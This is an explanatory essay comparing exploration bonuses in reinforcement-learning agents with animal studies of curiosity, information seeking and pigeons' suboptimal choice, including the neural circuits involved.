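# What animal exploration failures suggest about miscalibrated exploration drives in trained AI agents

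## Exploration drives and what it means for one to be miscalibrated

Exploration is behaviour that gathers information about an environment, rather than behaviour that collects a reward the animal or machine already knows how to get. The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) describes rats that leave a home cage with free food to explore a maze, and monkeys that give up some reward for information that earns them nothing. Engineers who train artificial agents by trial and error often build in a similar drive by adding a reward for encountering something new or unexpected. When these drives go wrong, an animal may wander when it ought to eat, or repeat a response that stopped working long ago, and an artificial agent may neglect its task to collect the extra reward. Whether we can learn anything about the artificial failures from the animal ones depends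 first on what such a drive is for and how we would measure its failure.

### Why an agent needs a reason to explore

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the agent's objective as the return, which is the total reward it expects from now on, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps away is then multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions. Early in training the policy is close to random, and learning makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

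This only works if random actions sometimes lead to reward, and often they don't. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the examples of a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. If the exit is twenty correct moves away and each move has four options, a random agent gets all twenty right about once in a trillion attempts. On all the others it receives no reward, so it can't tell good moves from bad ones. Researchers describe rewards this rare as sparse.

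A small penalty for trying things makes matters worse. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid, where any step off the path reset the agent's position. Success earned a reward of 1, and in one version each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128. The penalty doesn't change the ideal policy, since an agent that remembers the path never steps off it. Yet with the penalty, all six network designs finished with a success rate of 0.00. The agents moved randomly among squares they had already found to be safe until they reached the 128-step limit. An exploration bonus raised the success rate of the five designs with memory to between 0.17 and 0.58. The sixth stayed at zero because it had no memory and couldn't retain the path even if it found it.

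The bonus enters as a second term in the reward:

r = r_task + β r_intrinsic

Here r_task is the task reward, which represents what the designer wants done. The agent generates the intrinsic reward, r_intrinsic, when it meets something new, surprising or informative, and the weight β sets how much that reward counts. Barto stresses that the learning process works the same way wherever a reward comes from, so the algorithm that learns the task can also learn from the intrinsic reward. This makes the method easy to add, but it also creates a problem. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so half a point of weighted bonus influences the policy exactly as much as half a point of task reward.

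### Four things a bonus can measure

Novelty is how rarely the agent has met something before. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, a study that fits models of curiosity to human behaviour, writes it as

r_intrinsic = −log p(s)

where p(s) is the estimated frequency of state s in past experience. With natural logarithms, a state that made up half of all past visits pays 0.69 and one that made up a hundredth pays 4.6. A cruder version pays 1/N, where N counts the earlier visits, and so shrinks towards zero as the visits mount up.

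Surprise is how far an observation departs from what the agent predicted:

r_intrinsic = −log p(s′ | s, a)

Surprise is the improbability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. Many systems use the size of a prediction error instead. An event can easily be surprising without being novel, such as running into a colleague of ten years on a beach abroad. Surprise also need not fade with repetition, as novelty does. Every toss of a fair coin has a surprise of 0.69 (−ln 0.5), however many tosses the agent has watched.

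The same coin soon stops paying if the bonus measures information gain, which is how much an observation changes beliefs about how the world works:

r_intrinsic = KL( p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ) )

Here θ is the unknown parameters of the agent's model of the world, and D is the new data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. After a thousand tosses of a coin, one more barely changes the agent's estimate of the coin's bias. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that bonuses of this kind go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. With large models, computing the agent's beliefs exactly takes too much computation, so they have to be approximated.

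Learning progress is how fast prediction errors are shrinking:

r_intrinsic = ε_before − ε_after

In Hou and colleagues' version, ε is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error, and the two values are measured before and after the model's latest update. Halving the error gives a reward of 0.69. The agent gets no reward for a subject it has mastered or one it cannot learn, because in both cases the error has stopped changing.

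A fifth quantity, reward prediction error, has a similar name but a different use. Learning algorithms use it to correct their estimates of how valuable each state is. It is defined as δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the new state, minus the estimated value of the old one. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes dopamine neurons in monkeys that behave much like δ, with a burst of activity when a cue signals a larger reward than average and a dip when it signals a smaller one. The match is disputed, partly because dopamine also responds to new stimuli that predict no reward. *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations* reports that this response fades over repeated trials.

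### When a drive is miscalibrated

The intrinsic reward is miscalibrated if the policy that maximises return on the whole sum collects less task reward than the policy that maximises return on r_task alone.

By this test, most exploration bonuses are suspect. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) notes that policies which maximise a modified reward are generally not optimal for the original one. The best-known exception is a bonus of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state. In the discounted sum of these bonuses along any path, each later state's φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and so cancels, leaving only the starting state's term, which the agent's actions cannot change. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proves that some bonuses outside this form are safe too. The common ones have no such guarantee, and *A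 Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites gridworld experiments in which uncorrected bonuses led agents to settle on inferior policies.

In a toy example, an agent can either work at a task that gives a reward of 1 per step or watch a random display that gives no task reward but an intrinsic reward of 0.5 per step, which never fades. If β is the weight on intrinsic reward, working forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ) and watching forever has a value of 0.5β/(1 − γ). The discount cancels, so the agent's choice depends only on whether 0.5β exceeds 1. Below β = 2, the agent always works, and the bonus doesn't reduce its task reward. At exactly 2, it has no reason to prefer either option. Above 2, it always watches the display and earns no task reward. Raising β from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore takes the agent from a perfect score to zero, with no range in between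 where it is only slightly distracted.

Three repairs would return this agent to its task. The designer could change the signal to information gain, which a random display stops providing once the agent has learned the odds, lower β, or make the bonus fade. Suppose β is 4 and the bonus falls by a tenth with each step of watching. The display then gives 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and by the eighth step it gives 0.96, less than the task. The agent leaves after seven steps and never comes back. Strictly speaking, the drive still fails the test, because the agent gave up seven units of task reward, but over a run of 10,000 steps that is a loss of 0.07 per cent. Each repair addresses a separate fault, and experiments have found all three faults.

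An exploration signal can reward the wrong thing. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build the momentum to reach a flag on the hill. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues added a reward for distance from the valley floor. Early in training, this helped the car get further up the slopes. Later, the agent learned to avoid the flag because reaching it would have ended the extra reward. They also propose that a good signal would track the value of information, which is the rise in return that an ideal learner can expect thanks to what it has observed so far. Seeing an empty stretch of maze has some value because it narrows the search, but watching a screen of random pictures has none, so the attraction of curious agents to such screens, known as the noisy TV problem, counts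 as a fault in the signal.

A reasonable exploration signal may simply be weighted too heavily. In Crafter, a survival game, *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reports catastrophic results when the intrinsic reward is scaled by 2, but only a slight loss of performance at 0.5. These numbers do not carry over to other systems. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) found that the best scale for a different bonus in the same game was 0.005 with one learning algorithm and 0.001 with another, though from single training runs. The task also matters. On easy games, according to *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), an overly curious agent does worse than one with no bonus.

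The invisible-path experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues shows the same thing with the bonus weight fixed at β = 0.03. When the task penalized wrong steps, a bonus called E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, raised one network design from 0.00 to 0.55. When the task already rewarded each step forward along the path, E3B lowered the same design from 0.75 to 0.61 and a weaker design from 0.31 to 0.18. So a bonus can only be called well or badly calibrated for a particular task. The kind of bonus also mattered. A second bonus, which rewards only first visits within an episode, did much less damage and raised one design from 0.67 to 0.82.

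An exploration bonus can also be miscalibrated by lasting too long. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can keep the trained policy away from the optimum, and they want it to fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. The Crafter experiment also tested a bonus that did not decrease, and performance rose slightly at first but fell significantly later. Lidayan and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent faces 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 per pull. The agent also receives a bonus of ten times the entropy (roughly, the variety) of its last ten pulls. Pulling a wrong lever once in every ten pulls reduces the reward by an average of 1 per step but adds about 3.25 per step in bonus, using natural logarithms, so the agent kept switching between the right lever and the wrong ones. When the bonus instead tracked the number of different levers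 tried so far, which cannot rise above 100, the agent explored more than it did with no bonus and still settled on the right lever.

An exploration bonus can still affect an agent's behavior after it has stopped. Many agents keep a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to, and *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a past bonus for reaching a new area persists in that estimate. Until new experience corrects the estimate, the agent may go back for a reward that is no longer there. Lowering β does not help immediately, because it changes only future rewards.

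A miscalibrated bonus can still be better than no bonus. The definition concerns the policy that training targets, but an agent with sparse rewards and no bonus may never get near any good policy. A designer may sensibly accept some distortion in the final policy in exchange for getting learning started.

### Three failures in animals

Excessive neophilia is an attraction to new things so strong that an animal neglects its needs. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed painful electrified grids to do so. Whether such exploration is excessive depends on what the rat stands to find. It is worthwhile if it leads the rat to a new food source, but excessive if the rat starves while exploring an interesting maze.

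Perseveration is continuing a response after it stops being rewarded. A rat that used to find food in the left arm of a maze perseverates if it keeps turning left after the experimenter moves the food to the right arm.

In stimulus-bound responding, a cue triggers behaviour regardless of the outcome's current value. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a mild instance in monkeys. When some new visual patterns meant that no reward would follow, the monkeys quickly learned to stop licking in anticipation, but they kept glancing at those patterns for dozens of further presentations. Oudeyer and colleagues think this continued looking may be useful because it gives the brain longer to learn about new items, including those that signal bad outcomes.

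Some of these failures, including many cases of perseveration, come from too little exploration. The rat in the maze would find its food if it tried the other arm once. A stronger drive towards novelty might cure that rat, but it would make the neophilic one worse. Artificial agents also explore too much or too little. The ones that kept moving around on safe squares explored too little because they had no exploration bonus, but a badly chosen bonus can have the same effect. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents on pairs of slot-machine arms, one paying out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, with ten pulls per game. They added a reward for pulling whichever arm had paid out first. Occasionally the worse arm pays out first, and the agent then gets the most total reward, including the bonus, by pulling that arm for the rest of the game, however rarely it pays out. This looks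 like perseveration, but it results from the agent's reward rather than from damage.

### What stands in for the task in an animal

No one specifies an r_task for a rat. The nearest equivalent is what psychologists call primary reward, which Barto ties to behaviour that directly affects survival and reproduction, such as eating, drinking and escaping. Primary reward in turn stands in for fitness, or reproductive success. An animal cannot learn from fitness directly, because offspring come rarely and long after the thousands of choices that led to them, so fitness would be a very sparse reward signal. The animal learns instead from rewards generated by its own brain, which track fitness only loosely.

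An agent can do better when its rewards don't exactly match fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated agents in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, letting an agent learn from each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Rewards that copied fitness did poorly. The best one also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty, and the range of penalties that worked well was fairly narrow. Some of the other reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank enough but ate too little.

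A second simulation showed the same for something closer to curiosity. Food sat in closed boxes, and in one condition it appeared only in the second half of life. The best reward function gave a small reward for opening boxes, so the agents played with empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when the food arrived. In the longer paper, Singh and colleagues add that agents with other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less of what was in them.

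Fitness and felt reward therefore differ from the beginning, and the gap can widen. A reward function that does well on average over many environments may do badly in a particular one. If the food had never arrived, the playful agents would have spent their whole lives opening boxes without gaining any fitness from it.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* takes the more radical position that varied action is the objective, and food and water are means of sustaining it. It argues that an agent maximising only external reward would settle into a few repeated behaviours, whereas animals with full stomachs keep exploring, and zebrafish keep moving even where every place is equally good. If this is right, a rat that leaves its food for a maze is not failing. But in the box simulation, a search that selected only for fitness also produced play without food, so the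 behaviour alone cannot show which objective comes first. The dispute hardly matters for an artificial agent, because the designer chooses r_task. An experimenter can judge an animal's exploration by its effect on food, water and safety, but a rat may sometimes benefit from exploring in ways these measures don't capture.

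## How brains value advance information, and when animals overpay for it

When a rat leaves its food to explore a maze, it is hard to tell whether the exploration was worthwhile, because what the rat learns might help it find food later. Experimenters can avoid this problem by offering useless information. The animal chooses between two options, waits a few seconds, and then either gets food or doesn't. One option comes with a cue that indicates early whether food is coming, and the other comes with a cue that means nothing. The animal can't change the result after choosing, so the early cue gives it only non-instrumental information, and any food it gives up for that cue is a measurable loss.

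The idea is about 75 years old. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes an early version in which pigeons faced a white key while two schedules alternated unpredictably, one offering food every 30 seconds and the other none. Stepping on a pedal turned the key green or red to show which schedule was running. This had no effect on the food, but the pigeons readily learned to press the pedal.

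### The circuit

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka gave two macaques a similar choice between coloured targets. Both colours led to a large or a small drink of water with equal probability. One colour first produced a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other produced a random shape. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always.

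Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested whether the monkeys wanted early information only so they could get their mouths ready. They added a second cue to both options, which always revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it came. The monkeys could now prepare equally well either way, and they still chose to know sooner. When the two colours swapped meanings, the monkeys switched their choice to match.

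Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 47 neurons they identified as dopamine neurons. These neurons fired more when a target signaled that information was coming and less when it signaled a random shape. We wouldn't expect this from a reward prediction error for water alone, since both targets led to the same average amount of water. The pattern makes sense if the information itself counts as a reward. The response was also stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information, and in the other monkey it was stronger on days when that monkey chose information more often.

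The dopamine neurons receive signals from a longer pathway. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, trace it from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to the lateral habenula. Neurons along the way are active while a reward is uncertain and quieten once the animal learns the result. The lateral habenula is a small and very old structure that even the most primitive living vertebrates have. According to Hong and Hikosaka (2013), in *Diverse sources of reward value signals in the basal ganglia nuclei*, its neurons signal that a reward is worse than predicted, and they inhibit dopamine neurons. (Approach to new objects depends on another region, the zona incerta.)

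An animal that wants both juice and information has to weigh one against the other. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for where the brain does this, using nearly the same task for 565 people and four monkeys. Each person chose between two offers, each drawn as four stacks of coins, and the computer paid out one stack at random from the chosen offer. An offer's colour showed whether the person would learn straight away which stack it was. The monkeys saw bars instead of coins, chose with their eyes and received juice.

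People chose the informative offer 69 per cent of the time. On average, they would give up 1.00 cent per trial for it, or 17 per cent of the expected reward. The monkey in the paper's main example would give up 0.048 ml of juice, or 16 per cent. The amount given up corresponds to the weighted bonus, β r_intrinsic, expressed in cents or juice.

People paid 1.06 cents for information when the outcome was uncertain, and still paid 0.72 cents when it was already certain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. All the monkeys also paid more when the outcome was uncertain, and both species paid more for cues that came further ahead of the outcome.

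The kind of uncertainty also mattered. Suppose one offer gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another gives 0 a quarter of the time, 5 half of the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The second offer has more entropy, 1.5 bits against 1, because it has more possible outcomes. The first has the larger standard deviation, 5 against about 3.5, because its outcomes are further from the average. People and monkeys gave up more reward for information about offers like the first. They seem to value a cue by how much reward is at stake, which a bonus measured in bits does not account for. An agent with such a bonus would earn the same for learning the result of a coin toss whether the stake was a penny or a week's food.

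Bromberg-Martin and colleagues then recorded from 375 neurons in the lateral habenula and 294 in the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia that sends signals to the habenula. Many pallidum neurons responded to only part of an offer. For example, one responded to the information but not the juice, and another did the reverse. Many habenula neurons responded to the combined value of the juice and information, firing less as it rose. When one of these neurons fired more than usual in response to an offer, the monkey was less likely to choose that offer.

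To test whether the habenula affects choices or only reflects them, the researchers passed a weak current through it in two monkeys for half a second while an offer was on the screen. Stimulation during the second offer made both monkeys less likely to choose that offer, as if it held 0.164 ml less juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no detectable effect, perhaps because the monkeys had time to look at the options again before choosing.

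The current may also have activated nerve fibres that only pass through the habenula. It lowered the value of the whole offer, so the experiment shows that the habenula influences choices in which information matters, but not that information gets its value there. Bussell and colleagues found signs of an earlier stage in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In mice, different but overlapping groups of neurons there responded to odours that signalled upcoming information and to odours that signalled upcoming water.

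Raising people's dopamine levels didn't significantly change the average price they paid for information, although it should have if dopamine set the overall weight on information. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) gave 116 people L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, and another 116 a placebo. Everyone invested in a simulated stock market and could bid up to 99 pence to learn the value of their portfolio, or to avoid learning it, but couldn't act on the answer. Over 200 trials, the placebo group paid to know about 71 times and the L-DOPA group about 73 times.

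But the drug did change which information people wanted. The placebo group paid more for information when the market was rising than when it was falling. This difference disappeared in the L-DOPA group, because they were more willing to pay for news of large losses. In the terms used for artificial agents, the drug seems to have changed what counted as rewarding information while leaving β unchanged.

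### Paying for a cue with food

In all these experiments, the animals gave up little to get information. Psychologists also use a harsher test, often called the suboptimal choice task. Macías and colleagues describe its standard form, in which a hungry animal chooses between two symbols. If it picks the informative one, it sees a colour that means food will come in ten seconds on 20 per cent of trials, and a colour that means no food will come on the other 80 per cent. If it picks the uninformative one, it sees a colour that doesn't predict whether food will come, and food comes half the time. Over 100 trials, an animal that always picks the informative option gets 20 meals, and one that always picks the other gets 50.

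Pigeons prefer the informative option. In *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (González and Blaisdell, 2023), all eight pigeons were choosing it more than 70 per cent of the time by the end of training. In *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024), pigeons that chose with a single peck took it 92 per cent of the time. The review *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that both pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it gives a fifth as much food as the alternative.

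Rats are much less willing to give up food for advance information. González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, built the same 20-against-50 choice into a maze of doors and tunnels, and six rats took the informative route on only 6 per cent of free choices. The rats were slower to enter the tunnel that never led to food, so they had learned what the tunnels meant. Other rat experiments have given conflicting results. One laboratory found that rats came to prefer the informative option when the wait was at least 30 seconds, but did not find this preference in a later experiment with 50-second waits. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that rats like advance information but stop choosing it when it means losing a lot of food.

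Other mammals will give up some reward for advance information. Bussell and colleagues found that mice chose an informative port 68 per cent of the time when both ports gave equal amounts of water, and would give up more than half of their expected water for it. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that macaques became indifferent between options when the informative one gave 16 per cent less reward. Pigeons lose far more in the standard task, 60 per cent of the available food, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the pigeons' figure is a loss they accepted, not the point at which they became indifferent.

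In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon and colleagues report that goldfish learned what the cues meant but showed no preference for the option that provided them. An animal can therefore learn to predict food from cues without being drawn to situations that offer them.

### Why pay for news that changes nothing?

The simplest explanation is that information is a reward in itself, so a pigeon will give something up for it, as it would for seed. The monkey and human results fit this well. Both species gave up more for information when more reward was at stake, and the neurons that responded to water also responded to information.

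The idea that animals seek information to reduce uncertainty has trouble explaining some results from pigeons. If it were right, bad news should be worth as much as good news. Suppose a pigeon can peck a key that turns red on trials without food and stays white on trials with food. After one peck, the bird can know whether food is coming. Yet Ajuwon and colleagues cite several experiments in which pigeons made little effort to produce cues that signaled only bad outcomes. Rats, by contrast, preferred the informative option in a related test even when no conspicuous cue signaled food.

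A second difficulty comes from an experiment, cited by González and Blaisdell, that raised the share of bad-news trials from 80 to 90 per cent. This cut the entropy that the cues resolve from 0.72 to 0.47 bits and halved the food, but the pigeons' preference didn't change. A bird choosing this option for its information would have been giving up more food for about a third less information.

Pigeons may choose the informative option only for the chance of seeing the colour that signals food. Because that colour always comes before food, it becomes attractive through ordinary conditioning. The colour that signals no food should become equally unattractive, but if that effect is weaker, the pair of colours is attractive overall.

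McDevitt and colleagues tested a mathematical version called the Signal for Good News model. In this model, a cue becomes attractive when it signals that the wait for food has become shorter, and more so if the food was uncertain. After a long search, reaching the waiting period of either option already brings food much closer, so the good-news colour adds relatively little and the odds of being fed should decide the choice. The model therefore predicted, before the experiment and with no adjustable parameters, that pigeons would reverse their preference if choosing took longer.

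Pigeons chose the informative option less often when the choice phase was longer. They chose it 92 per cent of the time when the choice took a single peck, but 20 per cent of the time when the choice phase lasted 30 seconds on average. In a second experiment, with a shorter wait for food, they chose it 96 per cent of the time at 1.7 seconds, 65 per cent at 4.75 seconds and 6 per cent at 35 seconds. The odds of food and the information on offer were the same throughout, so pigeons don't value the cue at a fixed amount, whatever draws them to it.

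There is less support for the claim that pigeons ignore bad news. González and Blaisdell worked with birds that already preferred the informative option, and began giving them food half the time after its bad-news colour. The option now gave food on 60 per cent of trials instead of 20, which made it the better choice, but the birds chose it less. If they had been ignoring the bad-news colour, this change should have had no effect or made the option more attractive. One possibility is that the good-news colour stands out only in contrast to a reliably bad one, even though pigeons will not work to see the bad colour by itself. The result also fits the idea that pigeons want information, since the altered colour no longer signalled definitely whether food would come.

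Primate studies give another reason to doubt that good news fully explains the preference for information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledged in 2009 that their monkeys might have been overweighting the big-reward cue, as a gambler overweights the jackpot. If so, individuals that seek risk should also tend to seek information. The 2024 experiment found that people were mostly risk-averse and monkeys mostly risk-seeking, yet both species valued information more when it resolved more uncertainty. In humans this is an average result, and the effect was statistically significant in only 14 per cent of individuals. The goldfish raise a different problem, because they were capable of conditioning but still had no preference.

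A related idea is that animals enjoy looking forward to a reward, so early good news gives them longer to savour it. *The value of what's to come* used brain scans to look for this in people, and found a signal in the prefrontal cortex that tracked the pleasure of anticipation during the wait, and another in dopamine-rich midbrain regions that responded when a cue changed how much there was to look forward to. Savouring explains why early information is more attractive when the wait is long. The mice, for example, became indifferent to the cue once the delay had shrunk to somewhere between one and four seconds. But an animal that simply dislikes uncertainty would behave the same way, because a longer wait means more time not knowing.

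Responses to bad news should help distinguish the two, since someone who savours good news should dread bad news and try not to hear it. People in the stock-market experiment did pay less to hear about losses than gains. But the placebo group paid to avoid information on only about 28 of 200 trials, less than half as often as they paid to receive it. Savouring may add to the value of information in people without accounting for all of it. Pigeons can't report whether they enjoy the wait.

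### An animal that can leave

All of these explanations assume the pigeon's choice is a mistake and propose a mechanism for it. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, asked when the same choice would be right. In the wild, bad news can save time, because a predator that sees its prey is going to escape will abandon the chase and look for something else. The laboratory pigeon has to wait out the full delay whatever the cue indicates.

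Suppose it takes s seconds to find each opportunity, and food arrives 10 seconds after the animal chooses. The uninformative option gives half a meal per opportunity, and each opportunity takes s + 10 seconds:

uninformative rate = 0.5/(s + 10)

With the informative option, an animal that leaves on bad news waits the full 10 seconds only on the 20 per cent of occasions when food is coming. That averages 2 seconds per opportunity:

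informative rate, leaving on bad news = 0.2/(s + 2)

The second rate is higher when 0.2(s + 10) > 0.5(s + 2), which works out to s < 3.33 seconds. If the animal cannot leave, the informative option gives only 0.2/(s + 10), which is always worse. Multiplying by 3,600 gives the number of meals per hour:

| Search time | Informative, leaving on bad news | Uninformative | Informative, unable to leave |
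|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 240 | 164 | 65 |
| 3 seconds | 144 | 138 | 55 |
| 10 seconds | 60 | 90 | 36 |

When opportunities are easy to find, the animal does best to check many quickly and stay only for the good ones, but it loses too much by turning down four out of five when they are rare.

The same arithmetic explains why the cue has to come early. If it appears c seconds after the choice, an animal that leaves after a bad cue has already waited c seconds, and the average time per opportunity rises to s + 2 + 0.8c. Even if searching took no time, the informative option would be the better choice only if the cue came within 2.5 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that starlings strongly preferred the less rewarding option when its cue came just after the choice, but not when it came just before the outcome.

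The calculation also roughly predicts the behavior of McDevitt's pigeons, which switched to the richer option as the choice phase grew longer. With these odds, the break-even search time is always a third of the delay, or about 6.7 seconds for the 20-second delay in the first experiment and 2.7 seconds for the 8-second delay in the second. The birds' preferences matched the prediction when the search took one peck or 1.7, 30 or 35 seconds, but not when it took 4.75 seconds. The calculation fits less well if the five-second gap between trials counts as search time, because the birds with the 1.7-second schedule should then also have preferred the richer option. The Signal for Good News model predicts the same reversal, so these results can't be used to choose between the two.

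Macías and colleagues ran a sharper test, in which both options always fed the pigeons after a delay averaging 12.5 seconds, but only one showed whether the delay would be short or long. The birds chose the informative option 74 per cent of the time when the delays were 10 and 15 seconds, and 88 per cent when they were 5 and 20 seconds. A forager that can refuse long waits gains more from advance information when the delays differ more. Macías and colleagues argue that an animal that valued information for its own sake would not show this increase. Their argument isn't convincing, because Bromberg-Martin's monkeys and people also gave up more reward for information when the possible outcomes were further apart, and an intrinsic reward for information could depend on the spread of delays too.

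If information is valuable because it lets an animal leave, then giving animals a way to leave should make them value it more. González-Barriga and Orduña opened escape doors in their maze so that rats could leave a tunnel and start again. The rats soon left on more than 84 per cent of bad-news trials and never left on the others, but they still preferred the richer, uninformative route as much as before. They may have been right to, because that route was still better if the trip back to the start took more than about a third of the time needed to run the tunnel, wait at the end and return.

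The mice walked away on nearly every bad-news trial, although they got no extra water by doing so. If they chose information so that they could walk away, the mice that walked away most should have preferred information most strongly, but Bussell and colleagues found no strong correlation. A preference for information could still have evolved because leaving was useful, even if no individual mouse chose information for that reason.

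An animal deciding whether to leave also needs to distinguish a setback from a situation with no reward left. *Lateral habenula and periaqueductal gray neurons signal reward prediction error* (Lee and Hikosaka, 2026) describes two signals that may help it do this. The habenula responds briefly when things turn out worse than expected, while neurons in the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, stay active as long as the animal can still expect some reward. The balance between the two signals helped determine whether an animal kept going after a setback.

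However, the foraging explanation doesn't easily account for why pigeons work for good news but ignore the chance to see bad news. The good-news cue doesn't change what the animal does, because it would have waited for the food anyway. All of the extra food comes from acting on the bad-news cue. The two accounts can be reconciled if one describes what the preference is for and the other describes how it works. In nature, good news and bad news usually come from the same places, so a bird drawn to places where it sees reliable signs of food can also leave when those signs are absent, even if it doesn't value the bad news itself.

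### What a reward for information should depend on

A designer could easily build an artificial agent with the pigeon's problem. Suppose a meal is worth 1, and the agent also receives a bonus of β for each bit of uncertainty that a cue removes about the current trial. On average, the informative option then gives 0.2 in food and 0.72β in bonus, and the uninformative option gives 0.5 in food. If β is above about 0.42, the agent chooses the informative option every time. This preference will not fade with experience, because each trial brings new uncertainty for the cue to remove.

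An information-gain bonus would fade here, as it does with the coin, once the agent had learned the odds of the two options. Each cue would still signal that trial's outcome, but the bonus doesn't reward that.

Neither bonus depends on whether the agent can act on what it learns. A better measure is the agent's expected return if it sees the cue before deciding what to do next, minus its expected return if it must decide without the cue. In the foraging example with a one-second search, the cue raises the yield of the informative option from 65 meals an hour to 240 when the animal can leave, so the information is worth 175 meals an hour. When the animal can't leave, the yield is 65 with or without the cue, so the information is worth nothing. A bonus based on this difference would be zero in the pigeon's box and positive if the pigeon could leave. Lidayan and colleagues' proposal to reward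 the value of information rests on the same principle.

The pigeon results support this lesson only if pigeons are giving up food for information. If the good-news account is right, they are giving it up for a colour that they associate with food. They would then be misjudging how much task reward a cue stands for, as an agent does when its value estimates are wrong, and lowering the weight on an exploration bonus wouldn't correct that. We would learn nothing from the suboptimal choice task about how strong a drive for information should be. The evidence from monkeys and people is better on this point, because their preference for information depended on uncertainty and didn't follow their taste for risk, but they also overvalued it by much less.

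Tying the bonus too tightly to decisions the agent can already foresee would also be a mistake. Ajuwon and colleagues point out that curiosity is useful partly because an animal often can't tell what information will be good for when it first encounters it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka make a similar case for advance cues. An animal that learns from cues as well as rewards learns faster and more reliably, so it benefits from seeking places where such cues are plentiful. Standard models of reward learning depend on these cues but assign no value to finding them, and one popular algorithm, TD(λ), tends to avoid them.

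So an agent that is new to a task has some reason to give something up for cues before it knows how to use them. That reason gets weaker with every trial in which the cue doesn't change what the agent does. González and Blaisdell's pigeons each had at least 16 training sessions of up to 120 trials and never had a use for the colours, yet their preference for the option that showed the colours grew stronger as training went on.

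## How novelty starts an investigation and how familiarity ends it

An animal's interest in a new object usually fades, unlike the pigeons' preference for an informative colour. The animal approaches the object, sniffs or stares at it, and some minutes later ignores it. One process has to start the investigation, and another has to end it once the object is familiar. Research on how investigation starts has centred on the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, while research on how it ends has mostly concerned dopamine.

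### From a new object to an approach

*A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues, 2021) traces a chain of connections in the mouse brain. The prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobes, excites inhibitory neurons in the medial zona incerta. How strongly these neurons respond depends on how motivated the mouse is to investigate. They prompt the mouse to investigate an object or another mouse closely by inhibiting the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain.

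In *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled*, Ahmadlou told Neuroscience News that activating these cells made mice interact more with other mice and new objects, compared with familiar objects and food, and that inactivating them made investigations shallower and shorter. Activation therefore shifted the mice's preference from food towards novelty, although a hungry mouse might still have eaten first.

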